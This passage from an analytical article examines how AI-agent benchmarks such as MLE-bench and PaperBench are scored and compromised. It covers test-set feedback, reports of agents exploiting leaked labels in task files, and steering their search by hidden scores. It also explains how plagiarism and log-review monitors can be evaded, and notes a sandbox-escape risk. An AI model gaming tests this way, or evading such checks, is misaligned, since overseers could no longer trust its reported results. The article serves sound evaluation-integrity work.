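HASTE's own results provide direct evidence of this. In a smaller experiment, the team ran eight of the competitions with no lessons loaded. Three of the eight were ones that HASTE had failed at first and then won on the retry. Without lessons, HASTE won a gold medal in one of these three, on blindness detection. If one in three of the 13 retries had succeeded without lessons, the total would have reached about 61%. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the lessons may well account for much less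 than the 36-point gain.

The first attempts also weren't entirely cold starts. HASTE was building up its store as it worked through the benchmark, so even the earliest attempts had five entries available and one had 59. Grouping the attempts by the size of the store gives an odd pattern:

| Attempt | Entries in the store | Competitions | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5–21 | 11 | 8 |
| First | 29–59 | 11 | 1 |
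| Second, after a failure | 50–72 | 13 | 8 |

HASTE did much worse on first attempts when more lessons were available. The lessons probably didn't cause this, since the later competitions may have been harder for HASTE. But the pattern makes it hard to credit the later medals to the size of the store. HASTE failed in three competitions with 50 entries in the store and succeeded on the second attempt with 65 to 72.

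Some of the extra lessons may have come from the failed attempts. Kim and colleagues withheld competition-specific lessons during the retries so that the result would measure transfer between competitions. However, the coordinating agent could turn a lesson from a failed attempt into a domain lesson, and the published rules don't prevent HASTE from loading that lesson when it retries the same competition.

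The smaller experiment was meant to test how HASTE selects its lessons. The agent won medals in all eight competitions when it loaded only the lessons that matched the task, compared with five when it loaded all 159 lessons and five when it loaded none. If this is right, a large store doesn't help by itself, and a report should describe what the agent loads. However, all eight scores with matching lessons equal the scores in the main results to three decimal places, which suggests that the team reused the earlier runs. HASTE had won a medal in all eight competitions in those runs, so if they were reused, the perfect result follows from the choice of competitions and is weaker evidence for selective loading.

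Kim and colleagues report both 40.9% and 77.3%, describe the higher figure as a campaign result from a single seed, and note that 40.9% would put HASTE below every other agent in their comparison table. However, the table lists only the 77.3%, with a running time of 12 hours, which is the limit for one attempt. The retried competitions had up to 24 hours, in addition to the time HASTE had spent practising on other tasks.

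The same table lists PiEvolve's 12-hour entry at 74.2%. HASTE's first attempts succeeded only 40.9% of the time, but a reader who saw only the two scores would conclude that it is slightly better than PiEvolve at a new competition within 12 hours. The same problem arises whenever someone copies HASTE's higher score into a list of agents that start each competition afresh.

Performance after practice is still worth measuring, because a company that gives an agent similar tasks every week would care about it more than about performance from a cold start. A cleaner test would collect lessons from one set of competitions, then have the agent attempt each competition in another set once with the lessons and once without them. Kim and colleagues plan a held-out evaluation. Until there is one, readers need the first-attempt score with an empty store, the number of attempts at each task, and a list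 of the tasks the notes came from.

### What MLE-bench's checks can catch

Chan and colleagues provide two tools for enforcing the ban on viewing solutions. The first uses a language model to read the agent's logs and code and check whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to get data or code through unauthorised means. The team ran this tool on all medal-winning submissions from 2024. It flagged 14.1% of those from o1-preview with AIDE for handwritten predictions, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

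The second tool, Dolos, detects plagiarism in source code. It breaks each program into tokens, ignoring variable and function names, and records sequences of 23 tokens as fingerprints. It then measures the share of fingerprints that two files have in common. Chan and colleagues compare each submission with the 50 top notebooks from the same Kaggle competition. They disqualify any attempt that scores above 60% and flag it for review, but none of the 2024 medal winners scored that high.

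Dolos can catch an agent that copies a notebook and renames the variables, but not one that reads a winner's explanation, learns which model and data preparation to use, and writes its own code. An agent could also avoid detection by copying from a GitHub repository outside the 50 notebooks, or by adding enough code of its own to bring the similarity below 60%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reused high-level strategies are difficult to detect.

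Libraries and stored lessons contain strategies, such as a recommendation to use DeBERTa-v3-base. That recommendation shares no code fingerprints with anyone's notebook, and the log reader has little to flag because the agent got the advice from its own scaffold. The people who built the library may have read the winning solutions, but the rule applies only to the agent.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was relying on memorised solutions by rewriting all 75 competition descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o with AIDE scored 8.4 ± 1.0% on the rewritten versions and 8.5 ± 0.6% on the originals, so recognising the competition apparently made no difference. An agent with web access has more to gain from recognising a competition, because it can look it up. Running such an agent on both versions would give a rough idea of how much its score depends on finding pages about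 the competition.

### Open access or a fixed collection

Researchers use the internet all the time to look up documentation, read recent papers and check whether someone has already solved their problem. An agent that does this well is more useful. Cutting off internet access is the simplest policy, but an offline test can't measure this skill.

The benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 15 problems, each of which gives agents a scientific paper and a direction for follow-up research from one of the paper's authors. The agents have unrestricted internet access. Lee and colleagues argue that searching for information is essential to research, and that open access is acceptable here because these scientists know of no published work that already carries out the follow-up. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all the scientists' conditions, so the web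 evidently did not supply ready-made answers.

This argument doesn't apply to MLE-bench, where the answers are already public. It may also weaken over time for *Into the Unknown*, because the team has put the agents' papers and records of their work online, where a future agent could read earlier attempts at the same problem. Open access can also be unequal, since each agent can use the search tools built into its own scaffold.

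AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific research from the Allen Institute for AI, provides standard search tools. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) point out in *AstaBench* that without such tools, an agent may outscore others only because it has a better source of information. The tools search a shared collection of scientific papers and can hide anything published after a set date, so agents tested months apart can search the same literature. For one of the paper-finding tasks, the cutoff is 1 June 2025.

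Teams can still bring their own tools, but the leaderboard labels each entry as using standard tools, a custom interface or fully custom tools. Of the 22 types of agent that Bragg and colleagues tested, two used only the standard tools, eight had a custom interface and twelve were fully custom. Readers can use the labels to pick out the agents that are comparable.

MLE-bench would need to filter web pages by content rather than by date. A cutoff at the benchmark's release would leave every winning solution visible, because the competitions had already finished. A cutoff before each competition ended would hide the solutions but also most modern methods, and one of the Lite competitions dates from 2013. A better search collection would include current papers and software documentation but exclude pages about the 75 competitions. PaperBench takes a related approach, allowing web access but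 banning a list of sites for each paper.

AstaBench's coding and end-to-end research tasks provide only a notebook for running code, without the benchmark's search tools, so their results don't measure how much a shared search tool would help a machine learning agent.

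## Access to the grader during a run

Nothing technical on MLE-bench prevents a team from using the grader to show an agent how well each attempt worked. Kaggle doesn't release the test answers for all its competitions, so OpenAI provides scripts that split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. Teams run these scripts themselves and therefore have both the hidden answers and the code that scores submissions. Whether the agent sees a score depends on how the team builds its scaffold.

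Test-set feedback is any signal computed from the hidden answers that reaches the agent or its scaffold during a run. This feedback varies in strength, which changes what a medal means.

### Four levels of access

| Level | What the agent or scaffold learns | What a medal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Whether the file is valid | The submission chosen without test scores was good enough |
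| Medal stop | Whether a submission has earned a medal, which ends the run | At least one submission was good enough |
| Selection by test score | The test scores of all candidates, once the search is over | At least one submission was good enough |
| Steering by test score | The test score of each candidate while the search continues | The search found something that does well on this particular test set |

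MLE-bench provides a format check by default. The official tool runs the grader but discards the score, so the agent, like an engineer, has to choose a model before seeing how it performs on new data.

One line of code can determine whether an agent gets a format check or full access to the grader. Cobra Agent's validation tool used a different command, which returns the score, the medal thresholds and any medal won. A commenter noticed this in the team's published code. BenMyoung replied that the tool discards this output and tells the agent only whether the file is valid. The agent called the tool five times or fewer in some runs and more than 20 times in others. The published code fits BenMyoung's account, but the function that runs the command isn't public, so outsiders can't fully verify the account.

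BenMyoung also said that the output had been useful for debugging early in development. If developers use test scores to adjust their scaffold, later runs benefit from the hidden answers even though the agent never sees a score.

With a medal stop, the scaffold grades each submission and ends the run once one earns a medal. Even if the agent never sees a score, it doesn't have to work out which of its submissions is best. It also can't replace a medal-winning submission with a worse one, which sometimes happened when Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours.

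Given the same series of submissions, stopping a run at its first medal produces the same medal rate as selecting the submission with the best test score, because both count the run as a success if any submission crosses the bronze threshold. Stopping early can also lower the gold rate and the average percentile, because a run that ends at bronze can't go on to win gold.

Steering is the strongest level because the scores determine which solutions the system creates. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps a population of solutions and makes new variants of the ones with the highest fitness. If fitness is the test score, every generation depends on the hidden answers.

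### How selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent produces n submissions that are equally good, meaning that they would do equally well on an unlimited supply of new data. On a finite test set their scores still differ by luck. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected best score is:

E[best of n] = μ + c(n) × s, where c(10) ≈ 1.5 and c(100) ≈ 2.5

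For instance, if every submission has a true accuracy of 80% and s is half a percentage point, the best of 10 should score about 80.8% and the best of 100 about 81.3%.

Choosing by validation score avoids this problem. The winner's validation score is inflated in the same way, but luck on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data, so its expected test score is still 80%.

The effect on medals can be much larger than the effect on accuracy. If the bronze threshold is 1.5s above the true quality of the submissions, a single submission has a 7% chance of reaching it. The chance that at least one does so is 50% with ten submissions and 99.9% with 100. A little luck can move a submission many places in three Lite competitions where, OpenAI warns, the top score on the human leaderboard is very close to the median.

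Real submissions from one run usually share code and data, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the inflation smaller than the formula suggests. They also differ in quality, so selecting by test score picks out some that really are better. Even so, the agent has used information that an engineer wouldn't have when choosing a model.

### Why steering can add more

Selection happens once, from a fixed set of candidates. Steering repeats it, and the luck can accumulate.

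Suppose a system separately tries ten small changes to a solution. None improves the solution, but each shifts its test score at random with standard deviation d. Keeping the highest-scoring version raises the score by about 1.5d. If the system does this for ten rounds, starting each round from the version it just kept, the gains add up to about 15d after 100 submissions. Trying 100 such changes on the original solution and choosing once would raise the score by only 2.5d.

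This is an extreme case, because later changes often undo earlier lucky gains and there is a limit to how well a solution can fit a fixed test set. But it shows that the inflation depends both on the number of submissions and on whether each one built on the test scores of earlier ones.

Steering by test score also produces some improvement that would carry over to new data. The test score is usually a good guide to quality, so the search wastes less time on bad ideas. The system doesn't have to set aside training data or design a reliable validation method, which is a hard part of many Kaggle competitions. A score obtained this way therefore reflects both real improvement and fitting to the test set, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

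### The measured selection gap

The best available measurements of selection come from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which argues that a simple coding agent can match elaborate scaffolds. The paper reports results under two rules for choosing the final candidate: self-selection, which uses the agent's own validation scores, and oracle selection, which uses the hidden test scores.

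The experiment covers 29 MLE-bench competitions with a 24-hour budget. All the methods use the same model, GLM 5.2, and the same hardware. In the single-session method, Malena, one agent works for the whole period. Best-of-N runs a series of independent attempts, each starting from scratch and lasting up to six hours. The other three methods also run shorter attempts in sequence, but later attempts build on earlier ones. One method extends the latest solution, another extends the best so far, and the third chooses a solution using UCB1, a rule that balances good scores against options tried less often.

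| Method | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Extend the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Extend the best | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

Oracle selection would change the conclusion of this comparison. Under self-selection, the independent attempts come last, about five percentile points behind the single session. Under oracle selection, they come second and nearly match it. The independent attempts produced solutions about as good as the single session's, but the system was worse at identifying them. A team that selected solutions by test score would miss this weakness.

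Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the validation data. A single session tends to keep one validation split, so its scores are comparable with each other. Independent attempts each design their own split, so the scaffold has to rank scores that aren't comparable. In a follow-up with 12-hour budgets, giving the independent attempts a shared starting point and validation method cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But it also reduced the oracle percentile from 68.0 to 63.3, and the self-selected result didn't improve.

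Oracle selection raises medal rates too. For the single session on the 29 competitions, the rate was 59.4% with self-selection and 62.5% with oracle selection. The team also ran three agents in parallel on 14 competitions chosen to be neither too easy nor out of reach. The gap between the two selection methods was 8.3 points, and it grew to 19.7 when the agents could send each other messages. A medal stop gives the same medal rate as oracle selection from the same submissions, so these figures suggest that it could add a few points for one system and many more for another.

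None of these figures measures steering, because the agents in this experiment never received a test score. The researchers graded the submissions afterwards and worked out which one each rule would have picked, so both columns of percentiles come from the same set of submissions. Steering would have changed the submissions. Measuring the effect of steering would take two sets of runs of the same system, one guided by test scores and the other by validation scores, with both choosing their final submission by validation score.

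### LoongFlow

LoongFlow is an open-source agent from a Baidu team that evolves solutions over many rounds. Its leaderboard submission, *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), lists two GPUs, a 24-hour limit and Gemini 3 Flash as the model. Its medal rate was 62.7%, compared with 61.3% for MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which mainly used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

In the discussion under the submission, a commenter called AtrixTang pointed to the part of LoongFlow's code that grades each round's predictions against the hidden answers. The search uses the resulting score as its fitness signal. AtrixTang said the team had already acknowledged this in an earlier discussion of its code.

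AtrixTang considered this a form of data leakage, "fundamentally equivalent to training on the test set". Human entrants on Kaggle have to choose their models without seeing the private test scores that decide the final ranking. LoongFlow discards any change that does badly on the test set, which hides overfitting because no untouched data is left to detect it. AtrixTang's further argument that this effectively makes overfitting impossible is therefore less accurate.

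Another commenter, JunnHuo, raised a problem with singling out LoongFlow, though without defending the practice. When a team publishes only its final scores, nobody else can tell whether it used test scores during the search. JunnHuo suggested labels on the leaderboard, while AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for such systems. A maintainer replied that source code and full details of the method were not mandatory, and accepted the submission on 20 February 2026.

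Both commenters have a point. LoongFlow's openness let outsiders identify the feedback, but it doesn't make its score comparable with one from a system that had only a format check. The size of LoongFlow's advantage is unknown, and the published runs can't show whether it would also have scored well with validation scores.

### KAPSO

KAPSO, the system behind the Leeroo entry, stops a run once a submission earns a medal, as Nadafian and colleagues disclose in their paper. The published code grades every valid submission and checks for a medal after each one.

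Leeroo's 50.7% is therefore the share of runs in which at least one submission earned a medal before the time or money ran out. For most other entries, the medal rate is meant to be the share of runs in which the agent's chosen submission earned one. The paper compares the two kinds of figure directly, including Leeroo's 50.7% and R&D-Agent's 35.1%. Stopping the run at a medal favours Leeroo, though it may explain only a small part of the wide 15.6-point gap.

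The paper doesn't make clear whether any test scores also guided KAPSO's search. KAPSO is generally designed to learn from the evaluator's feedback after each experiment, and on MLE-bench the grader returns a score along with the medal. A commenter who reviewed the code in March 2026 found only the medal-based stopping rule.

A disclosure statement can easily leave out a medal stop. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) states that the scaffold of the Orze agent does not expose signals from the held-out test set to the agent. It adds that the developers chose submissions by cross-validation, which rules out selection by test score. But the first statement alone could also be true of a system with a medal stop, since the scaffold can end a run without giving the agent any information.

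### Disarray

Disarray had the highest score of the four, 77.8%, using an ensemble of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its lead was largest on the High competitions, where it won medals in 71.1%. No other entry on the leaderboard at that time was above 42.2%.

The team reported that its agent used test-set feedback, and OpenAI later listed the entry separately, along with LoongFlow. Neither source code nor a paper was available in March 2026, so outsiders could not determine how the feedback worked. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, which is very favourable to Baidu, describes the feedback as binary and coming from the private test set, and accuses Disarray of exploiting a loophole.

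Even if the feedback was binary, its strength would depend on how it was used. A yes-or-no answer that only ends the run is a medal stop. If the agent sees the answer and keeps working, it could use it to steer the search, for example by abandoning every approach that gets a "no". The team's self-report is good evidence that the score isn't comparable with the others, but it doesn't show how many of the 77.8 points came from the feedback.

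### The dispute over FM-Agent

Baidu's FM-Agent, also called Famou-Agent, has three leaderboard entries, with scores of 43.6%, 59.6% and 64.4%. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports the 43.6% score and suggests that the agent can outperform most human machine learning researchers on some complex tasks. That comparison is fair only if the agent, like the humans, worked without access to private test scores.

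In March 2026, a commenter on the MLE-bench GitHub repository claimed that the agent's published code used them. All three entries linked to the same code repository. By the commenter's account, its only evaluator for MLE-bench was an example for the insult-detection competition, which graded every candidate on the hidden test set and calculated its fitness as:

fitness = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) + b

Here x is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. A search that uses this formula is therefore guided by test scores. The first term is always between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a medal ranks above any candidate without one.

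The Famou-Agent team had said in a leaderboard submission thread that its agent gets feedback only from a separate validation set. The commenter replied that no version of the repository contained code for scoring on validation data, and that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March, after people began raising concerns about test-set feedback.

BenMyoung later said, on 26 March, that the linked code was for the first version of the agent, not the version behind the top score. Machine Heart later wrote that the 64.4% entry used no private feedback or external data, but gave no evidence. It also placed that entry after OpenAI separated the disputed results on 23 March, but the entry is listed with the date 23 February.

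Nobody in the dispute is clearly neutral. BenMyoung was defending a competing entry against complaints about its transparency. The original commenter mentioned no connection to any entry but proposed merging the separated results into one leaderboard, which would have returned Disarray to first place.

If the commenter quoted the code correctly, FM-Agent's developers wrote an evaluator that guides the search by test score. This doesn't prove that they used it for the leaderboard runs. The evidence that they did is stronger for the 43.6% entry, which came from the first version, than for the two later entries. Logs from the original runs could resolve the question for all three by showing which score the search received at each step.

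### Leaked labels in the task files

An agent can also get hidden answers without any access to the grader, because some of the benchmark's task files contain them by mistake. OpenAI's list of known issues includes four such competitions:

- **Gesture recognition:** the test files still include the labels for each recording.
- **Smartphone positioning:** the test folders include logs from the reference receiver, which make a perfect score trivial.
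- **Kidney segmentation:** the test folder includes the outlines that the agent is supposed to draw.
- **Random Acts of Pizza:** the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and one field can name the person who gave the pizza.

Agents do find these leaks. One team noticed a perfect score on gesture recognition while reviewing its agent's logs. The agent had found the labels in the test files and could convert them into the required format without training a model.

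Four competitions account for 5.3 percentage points of the full medal rate. The pizza competition is also one of the 22 in Lite, where it accounts for 4.5 points. Two equally capable agents could have medal rates that differ by this much if one searches the files more thoroughly or is told not to use leaked answers.

The benchmark's maintainers are responsible for these leaks and can remove them by correcting the task files. Every agent receives those files, so an agent with only a format check can exploit the leaks. Test-set feedback comes from a team's own scaffold, so correcting the task files would not remove it.

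In early 2026, the leaderboard put both problems in one column, "Known Leakage", with ticks for Disarray and LoongFlow. According to the footnote, some tasks were exploitable, and a tick meant that a team had said its agent used leaked test labels. But the objection to LoongFlow was that test scores guided its search, not that it used leaked labels. Leeroo had no tick even though its paper disclosed the medal stop. An entry without a tick could be clean, or its team might not have reported anything.

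Disarray may have involved both problems. Machine Heart cites Disarray's zero error on GPS tasks as a sign of cheating through feedback. That result fits the leak in the smartphone competition at least as well, since an agent could get a perfect score there without any feedback.

OpenAI has postponed the corrections until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing entries. In the meantime, Brilliantov and colleagues wrote their own fixes for the gesture, smartphone and kidney competitions. These fixes remove the leaked files or labels and leave the test answers unchanged. They used the corrected tasks when comparing their agent with other teams' systems. The selection gaps of 1.9 and 6.8 points come from the original tasks, so three of the 29 competitions behind those figures still had leaked labels.

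## PaperBench and developers' model reports

An MLE-bench score comes from a fixed calculation, so every team that grades the same file of predictions should get the same result. On PaperBench, a judge decides which rubric requirements a submission meets, and another judge might decide differently. To interpret a PaperBench score, a reader therefore needs to know which judge graded the submission, as well as the hardware, time limit and internet access.

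### The original setup

Starace and colleagues gave each agent one A10 GPU and up to 12 hours per paper, and ran six models three times on each of the 20 papers. The agents had internet access, a key for downloading models and datasets from Hugging Face, and an OpenAI account with $1,000 of credit. The 12 hours did not include time the scaffold spent retrying failed calls to the language model, so a provider's errors and rate limits took up little of the agent's working time.

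After each run, the team copied the agent's code to a fresh machine, also with an A10, and ran a script the agent had written to reproduce the results. This prevents an agent from getting credit for numbers it wrote in without running the experiments. The task instructions told agents that the script could run for up to seven days, but the team capped it at 12 hours. The mismatch did no harm in 2025, when the average script took 5.5 minutes, but it could hurt a later agent that followed the instructions and planned a two-day training run.

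Agents in PaperBench could browse the web, but each paper had a blacklist containing the original authors' code and any other online replications. A simple program searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses, and people reviewed the matches, disqualifying 10 of 646 runs and scoring them as zero. PaperBench's detailed results show that six of these runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. That is 1.5% of all runs, but about one in ten of Gemini's. A team that skipped this check would let such runs keep their scores, and even with the check, a team would miss copies of the code at addresses that aren't on the blacklist.

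### Longer runs, code-only grading and the human baseline

Starace and colleagues also tested a longer time limit with the scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early. o1 scored 24.4 ± 0.7% in 12 hours and 26.0 ± 0.3% in 36 hours, a gain of about one point per doubling of the time limit. Newer agents gain much more per doubling on MLE-bench.

The code-only version, PaperBench Code-Dev, changes the score far more. The full rubric has three kinds of requirement:

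- **Code development:** the code appears to implement something correctly (3,674 requirements).
- **Execution:** a particular step ran successfully when the team ran the agent's script (4,076).
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a result in the paper (566).

Code-Dev keeps only the code development requirements and drops the other 56%, nearly all of which agents fail. On the full benchmark, o1 with the early-stopping ban scored 24.4% overall, with 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution and 0% on matching results. On Code-Dev, it scored 43.4%.

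One can't reliably convert one score into the other. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The line gives the right average for o1, but the correlation is only 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for about a quarter of the variation in full scores. An agent that writes plausible code but never gets it to run could score well on Code-Dev and badly on the full PaperBench.

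Some teams reduce the benchmark further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* uses a smaller "lite" set of Code-Dev papers and caps its baseline agents at one hour. Its scores and o1's 43.4% therefore reflect different sets of papers and different time limits, though o3-mini is the judge for both.

For PaperBench's human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The often-quoted human score of 41.4% is the best of three attempts on three of the papers, after 48 hours of work.

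The human score is more comparable to o1's 26.6% on the same three papers than to the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged over all 20, although o1's figure is an average and the human score is from the best attempt. The ranking also depends on the time limit, since o1 was ahead in the early hours and the humans overtook it only after 24 hours.

### The judge as a setting

To choose a judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and measured how well several models agreed with the human grades. Random guessing gets an F1 score of 0.49 on this test.

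| Judge | F1 against human grades | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. o3-mini's accuracy was 0.94 on requirements for matching results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code development. Code-Dev is cheaper partly because it grades only code development, which o3-mini judges least accurately.

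An F1 score doesn't show whether a judge is strict or lenient. Suppose a submission meets 200 of 1,000 equally weighted requirements, so its true score is 20%. A strict judge passes 150 of the 200 and wrongly passes 16 of the other 800. A lenient judge passes 190 of the 200 and wrongly passes 80 of the other 800. Their F1 scores are almost the same, 0.82 and 0.81, but the strict judge gives the submission 16.6% and the lenient one gives it 27.0%.

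These numbers are invented, but low scores make the problem realistic. When an agent fails most requirements, the judge has many more chances to wrongly pass a requirement than to wrongly fail one. A more accurate judge could easily lower the scores of weak agents.

"Graded by o3-mini" does not fully describe the judge, because the way it reads the submission also matters. The original judge grades each requirement separately and, if the code is too long, sees only the files it has ranked as most relevant. Starace and colleagues also tried grading whole branches of the rubric at once. This cut the cost to a tenth on one submission and gave a similar score, but they found the results unsatisfactory in other cases.

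### AiScientist

A recent result shows how several of these settings can change together. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind MARS), presents AiScientist, a system in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialists in reading papers, planning, coding and running experiments. The specialists keep their plans, logs and findings in shared files so that later agents can continue the work. With the model GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.7% on the full benchmark.

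The AiScientist team gave each run one H20 GPU and 24 hours on both PaperBench and MLE-bench Lite, which it described as "matching the standard setting". The 24-hour limit is the MLE-bench default but double what Starace and colleagues used on PaperBench, and the H20 matches neither benchmark's original GPU. PaperBench doesn't restrict time or hardware, so the team broke no rule, but a reader who took the phrase literally would think the conditions were the same as in 2025.

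| Setting | Original main experiment | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GLM-5 |
| Scaffold | BasicAgent, one agent | AiScientist, a team of agents |
| GPU | 1 × A10 | 1 × H20 |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| GPU for the final reproduction | A10 | Not stated |
| Judge | o3-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| Runs per paper | 3 | Not stated |
| Score | 21.0 ± 0.8% | 33.7%, no standard error |

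The 12.7-point gap between the two scores combines the effects of all these changes. The H20 has far more memory than the A10, which helps with papers that use large models, and the longer limit leaves time for more experiments. Both should raise AiScientist's score. But the new judge could raise or lower it, and Chen and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.4 compares with human graders.

There is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge. The team also ran the two scaffolds from the 2025 paper under its own conditions. BasicAgent scored 19.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 22.6% with GLM-5, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%, even though both models are much newer and had twice as long. These models may have stopped early, as most models did in 2025, but that would not explain why IterativeAgent, which forbids early stopping, scored only 22.4% with GLM-5. o1 had scored higher with IterativeAgent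 on an A10 in half the time. A stricter judge would explain both results, but so would a scaffold that suits newer models badly. The 33.7% is therefore not necessarily inflated.

Regrading would help to settle this without running any agent again. If o3-mini graded the AiScientist submissions, or GPT-5.4 graded the original Claude ones, the change in score would measure the effect of the judge alone. At the 2025 price, o3-mini could grade a full set of 20 submissions for about $1,320.

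The comparison between AiScientist and the two older scaffolds is much stronger, because all three used the same models and the same judge under one protocol:

| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) | AiScientist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3 | 20.6 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 33.7 |

A strict or lenient judge would shift all three scores, although not necessarily by equal amounts. The results also have no standard errors, and single PaperBench runs can be very noisy. In 2025, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper. But noise can't explain why AiScientist came first of the three systems on all 20 papers with each model. If the systems were equally good and the papers independent, the chance of this happening with one model would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

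With GLM-5, AiScientist outscored IterativeAgent while spending less on the language model, at $12.20 per paper compared with $54.90. The comparison supports the claim that AiScientist is a better scaffold than these two for these models. It doesn't show how AiScientist would compare with a newer scaffold, or what it would score in 12 hours on an A10.

The team also ran Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions, and it scored 29.5%. Chen and colleagues rightly call this a reference point, not a matched baseline, since both the model and the scaffold differ. The result was also closer, as AiScientist with GLM-5 did better on 14 papers and Codex on six. Without repeated runs, chance could plausibly explain this difference.

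Repeats would have been expensive because the judge has to check thousands of requirements. Grading 20 submissions with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, while AiScientist's model fees with GLM-5 came to about $244. In 2025, running the agent was the larger expense: one pass of o1 through the benchmark cost about $8,000, and grading cost about $1,320.

AiScientist's main results contain seven full sets of scores, one for Codex and three for each of the other models. Grading all seven once costs about $5,800, and grading three runs of each would cost about $17,500. A small team has good reason to run fewer repeats at that price, but it should still report the number of runs.

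### How the Inspect version changes the defaults

Settings can also change when someone rewrites a benchmark for other software. The UK AI Security Institute maintains a version of PaperBench for Inspect, its open-source framework for testing AI systems. The institute labels this version a work in progress and lists many of its differences from the original.

By default, an agent in this version gets six hours, half the original limit, and may exchange at most 100 messages. If each action and its result count as two messages, the agent can take only about 50 actions. A fast agent could reach the message limit long before six hours, so more time wouldn't help it. Users can change both limits, but readers can't tell whether they did if a report gives the setup only as "PaperBench, run in Inspect".

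The default scaffold differs in less visible ways as well:

- It doesn't remind the agent of the remaining time every few steps, as the original does.
- Its clock doesn't subtract the time spent retrying failed calls to the model.
- It has a different set of tools and a different way of shortening long conversations.
- It doesn't let the agent start Docker containers. The original does, so an agent there can test its script in a clean environment, but the same access could let it escape the sandbox.

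The last change seems sensible for security, but it makes the task harder because the agent has fewer ways to check whether its script will work on a fresh machine.

Inspect runs 23 papers by default, the 20 in the published results plus three meant for development. Users have to select the original 20 to get a comparable average. The default judge is a dummy that scores everything as zero, so users also have to choose the working judge, which supports only OpenAI models.

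The institute advises users to keep the same judge when comparing agents, and notes that the original paper used a January 2025 version of o3-mini. This is good advice, but a team can't keep using a commercial model after the company withdraws it. Saving the submissions would let a later team grade old and new work with the same judge.

The version of the port can also affect results. In an earlier version, the agent's script ran in the same sandbox where the agent had worked, and the judge was only a placeholder. The institute warned that leftover software could affect the outcome. A script that didn't install a required package might succeed there and fail on a fresh machine. The current version runs the script in a fresh sandbox, as the original benchmark does.

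### What OpenAI discloses in its system cards

OpenAI has used both benchmarks in its system cards, the safety and capability reports it publishes with new models. The table shows how OpenAI describes these evaluations.

| Model and year | Tasks | Browsing | Attempts | Time limit | GPU | Judge or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | PaperBench, no subset stated | Off | One | Not stated | Not stated | Judge not stated |
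| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 10 PaperBench papers | Off, also compared with on | One | Not stated | Not stated | Judge not stated |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 2025 | 10 PaperBench papers | Off | One | Not stated | Not stated | Judge not stated |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 2025 | 30 MLE-bench competitions | Not stated | One or several | 24 hours, sometimes up to 100 | One, type not stated | Bronze medal or better |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 72 problems in MLE-Bench Revised | Not stated | Up to three scored submissions | Not stated | Not stated | Percentile among AI solutions |

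In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported PaperBench scores of 24% for o4-mini and 18% for o3, and put o1 one point behind o4-mini, which implies about 23%. In the PaperBench paper, o1 scored 13.2% with BasicAgent and 24.4% with IterativeAgent. OpenAI did not specify its scaffold in the card, but it was probably closer to IterativeAgent, given o1's score.

OpenAI turned browsing off because information about the papers is available online. This is stricter than the original rule, which allowed browsing outside the blacklist, but it may have had little effect on scores. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can use a web browser, OpenAI reported similar scores with and without browsing, even though the papers' code was online. This is useful evidence for that agent in 2025, but a later agent that is better at searching might still benefit from browsing.

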